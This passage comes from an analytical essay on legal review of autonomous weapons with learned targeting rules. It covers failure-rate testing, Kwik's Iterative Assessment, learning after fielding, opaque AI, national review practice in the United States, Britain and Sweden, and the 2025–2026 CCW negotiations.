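| Restrictions on use | Tested conditions only; no civilians expected in the area; an operator approves every release until engineers fix the fault with ruts |
| Triggers for renewed review | Retraining; a new threshold, camera or processor; a new region or season; any confirmed wrong strike |

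The 600 flights support a wrong-release rate below about 0.5% per flight, at 95% confidence. This doesn't contradict the four violations, because few of the flights may have passed over a truck beside deep ruts. The reviewer can't compare the 1.25% with a limit on wrong releases per flight without knowing how many such trucks the munition is likely to encounter on each flight.

Missile launchers are heavy and leave ruts, so a commander who was prohibited from flying the munition over rutted ground would have to avoid the places where launchers are likely to be. The file therefore requires an operator to approve every release instead. The munition then no longer operates autonomously, and the army may prefer to wait for a better version.

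The other known failure is that the rule does not take account of civilians near a launcher, and the reviewer can't fix this by asking for more trials. The commander therefore has to judge before launch whether an attack would be proportionate. Limiting flights to ten minutes helps, because civilians have less time to arrive after the commander has checked the area.

The model version has to identify the whole installed system, not only the learned parameters. If engineers lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, the parameters would stay the same, but the munition would release on more vehicles. The earlier trials would be poor evidence of how often it releases wrongly.

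### Iterative Assessment

Kwik's Iterative Assessment proposes a way to handle failures that nobody could reasonably have found before fielding. Reviewers would reconsider a system as reports of its use come in, and commanders would apply the same information to current and future attacks.

In one of his hypothetical cases, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the software misreads a pattern on traditional clothing. Testers had included the region's usual clothing in their tests, but the error occurs only when the drone views the pattern from a particular angle. Several platoons report similar incidents.

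A hypothetical example shows why sharing these reports matters. If the error occurs in one of every 5,000 encounters with civilians, a test with 2,995 encounters has about a 55% chance of missing it. If twenty platoons each have 500 encounters in a month, they should expect about two wrong attacks in total. But each platoon has only about a 0.5% chance of seeing two, so its commander could easily mistake a single wrong attack for an isolated accident. An office that receives reports from all the platoons is more likely to notice that both victims wore the same pattern, and it can suspend the drones while testers investigate.

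Kwik's other case concerns a language model that helps officers analyse targets. Officers under pressure write urgent prompts, which lead the model to favour speed over accuracy. After a month, an outside organisation reveals that many approved targets were civilian. Testers might have found the fault by simulating a stressful operation, but Kwik points out that people who know they are in a simulation may write differently. Rewording tests could also help, using calm and urgent versions of the same request, but someone would first have to suspect that urgency mattered.

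Kwik presents the framework as best practice for armies that act in good faith and have already carried out the required tests and precautions. He does not claim that existing law requires all of it, but he argues that the spirit of humanitarian law requires feasible steps to prevent an error from recurring once the risk can be known. There is also a more ordinary legal reason to share reports, because a commander who knows that the drones misread a clothing pattern must consider this when planning precautions and can hardly argue that another death from the same error was unforeseeable.

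The framework depends on armies finding out about their errors. In the language model case, only an outside report revealed them. A state that investigates few of its strikes could repeat its reviews every month and still learn little.

### Weapons that learn after fielding

A munition that keeps learning during use may no longer match the version the reviewer approved. Kwik lists a ban on such learning among the safeguards others have proposed. The 18 December 2025 version of the UN negotiating text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is narrower. It calls on states to ensure that a system can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This would arguably allow a munition's classifier to change, as long as the permitted targets, area and time limit stayed the same.

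Learning in the field lets a weapon adapt as conditions change, but it can also adapt through updates made at a base. If the enemy starts covering launchers with a new kind of netting, a frozen rule may miss them or mistake covered trucks for launchers. Drones can record images of the netting, engineers can retrain the rule at the base, and testers can compare the old and new versions before the army installs the update. This is slower than learning in flight, but reviewers know which version they are approving.

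The December text would also require a review of any modification with "a significant impact" on target identification, selection or engagement. Deciding what counts as significant is the hard part. An engineer might call the update in the earlier regression-test example minor because it changed so few outputs, but a reviewer who saw that it doubled the number of wrong releases would want a full review.

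### When nobody can explain the output

Kwik and Van Engers examine the legality of opaque AI, meaning systems whose workings people cannot readily interpret. Armies want systems that decide faster than an opponent and keep working when the enemy jams communications. Such systems must operate in complicated surroundings that they can observe only in part and that may change while they calculate. Simple rules often don't work well there, so engineers turn to more opaque models.

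Opacity makes it harder to foresee what a weapon will do and to explain afterwards why it did it. Commanders need to foresee its behaviour to take precautions, and investigators need to explain it to tell whether, for example, a strike on a bus came from a faulty rule, bad data or a reckless launch. Kwik and Van Engers also warn against examining only the targeting software. The same perception software may control both navigation and target recognition, so a change meant to improve navigation could affect which vehicles the munition attacks.

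They find that humanitarian law does not regulate opaque AI directly, but that opacity can prevent states from meeting other obligations. They write in the abstract that using fully opaque AI "could violate international law", but go further in the introduction, where they say that AI with no degree of interpretability is inconsistent with states' obligations.

Even the stronger claim may apply to few weapons, because testers can usually learn something about how a rule behaves from sensitivity analysis and repeated trials. Whether this is enough depends on what the law requires people to understand. A commander who has reliable failure rates and a list of known faults may be able to take adequate precautions. But investigators can't explain an individual strike from these rates, so a state would also need to keep the images and parameters they require.

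### Reviews in the United States, Britain and Sweden

US Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, followed by realistic testing. The tests must provide enough confidence that a system works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive sets no failure rate. After initial operational testing, further changes require regression tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. If machine learning changes how the system operates, the system must be tested again.

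Lawyers conduct a preliminary review before formal development and another before fielding. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at both stages. Before development, the approving officials are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

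The senior review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons or certain supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis would probably fall within these exemptions in their defensive roles, although the Tornado and Iran Air shootdowns show that supervised air defence can fail badly. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

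The presidential memorandum of June 2026 set a September deadline for updating the policy. That deadline has passed, and no revised directive appears to be public.

In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre conduct the reviews. They consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering or environmental damage, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and how the law may develop. Sweden has had a review body since 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36. It includes legal, military, medical and technical experts, and can urge the responsible authority to change a design, choose an alternative or restrict how the army uses a weapon.

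Sweden's mixed review body seems well suited to reviewing learned rules. A lawyer may not notice that 1,000 test images came from only 20 vehicles, and an engineer may not realise that a small group of errors consists entirely of ambulances. British reviewers can also ask engineers for help, but they have to know which questions to ask.

### The Geneva talks

The UN expert group's text changed considerably between December 2025 and September 2026. Under the December version, states "should" conduct legal reviews, test systems in realistic simulations, and reduce both bias in data and automation bias, in addition to their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, wanted these measures to become the basis for legal rules, and pointed out that Article 36 already makes weapon reviews a legal obligation.

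The July 2026 draft went further on testing. According to the ICRC, it called for tests in realistic and variable operational environments and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also covered traceability and explainability. The ICRC considered the provisions on testing, predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control.

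Some governments objected that terms such as "reliability" and "predictability" were not agreed concepts in humanitarian law and had no shared interpretation. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the meeting on 3 September, records the chair saying he had kept the terms because many delegations valued them, and had added clarifications. Human Rights Watch reported that both words had been removed by the time the group adopted its report by consensus the next day.

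In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair says the requirement behind the adopted safeguards is that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring reliability. If trials show that a munition strikes the wrong vehicle on 30% of flights in fog, its users may understand it very well, but it is still unreliable.

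The wording on legal reviews became firmer over the same period. The December text had used "should", but Türkiye's statement listed the paragraph on reviews among those that now used "must". However, the chair had removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing. The December text said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures. Without that paragraph, the text says less about what must follow when a weapon fails its review.

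The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for a group of governmental experts. Anews reports that the group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". The article cites a Swiss broadcaster's report that most countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count halfway through the conference.

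The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. In its working paper, the ICRC says it can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations, partly because the weapons might strike people who are wounded or surrendering.

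Russia says that existing humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and sees no convincing case for further restrictions. It wants each state to decide how to exercise human control, and argues that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. Türkiye also opposes using the expert group's text as the basis for a binding treaty.

States that consider existing law sufficient can argue that it already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any technology. A new treaty with vague words such as "predictable" might add little. But existing law works only if states review weapons seriously and act on the results. When a government keeps its reviews secret, outsiders can't tell whether it tested a learned rule on 600 independent flights or on 600 images of the same truck.
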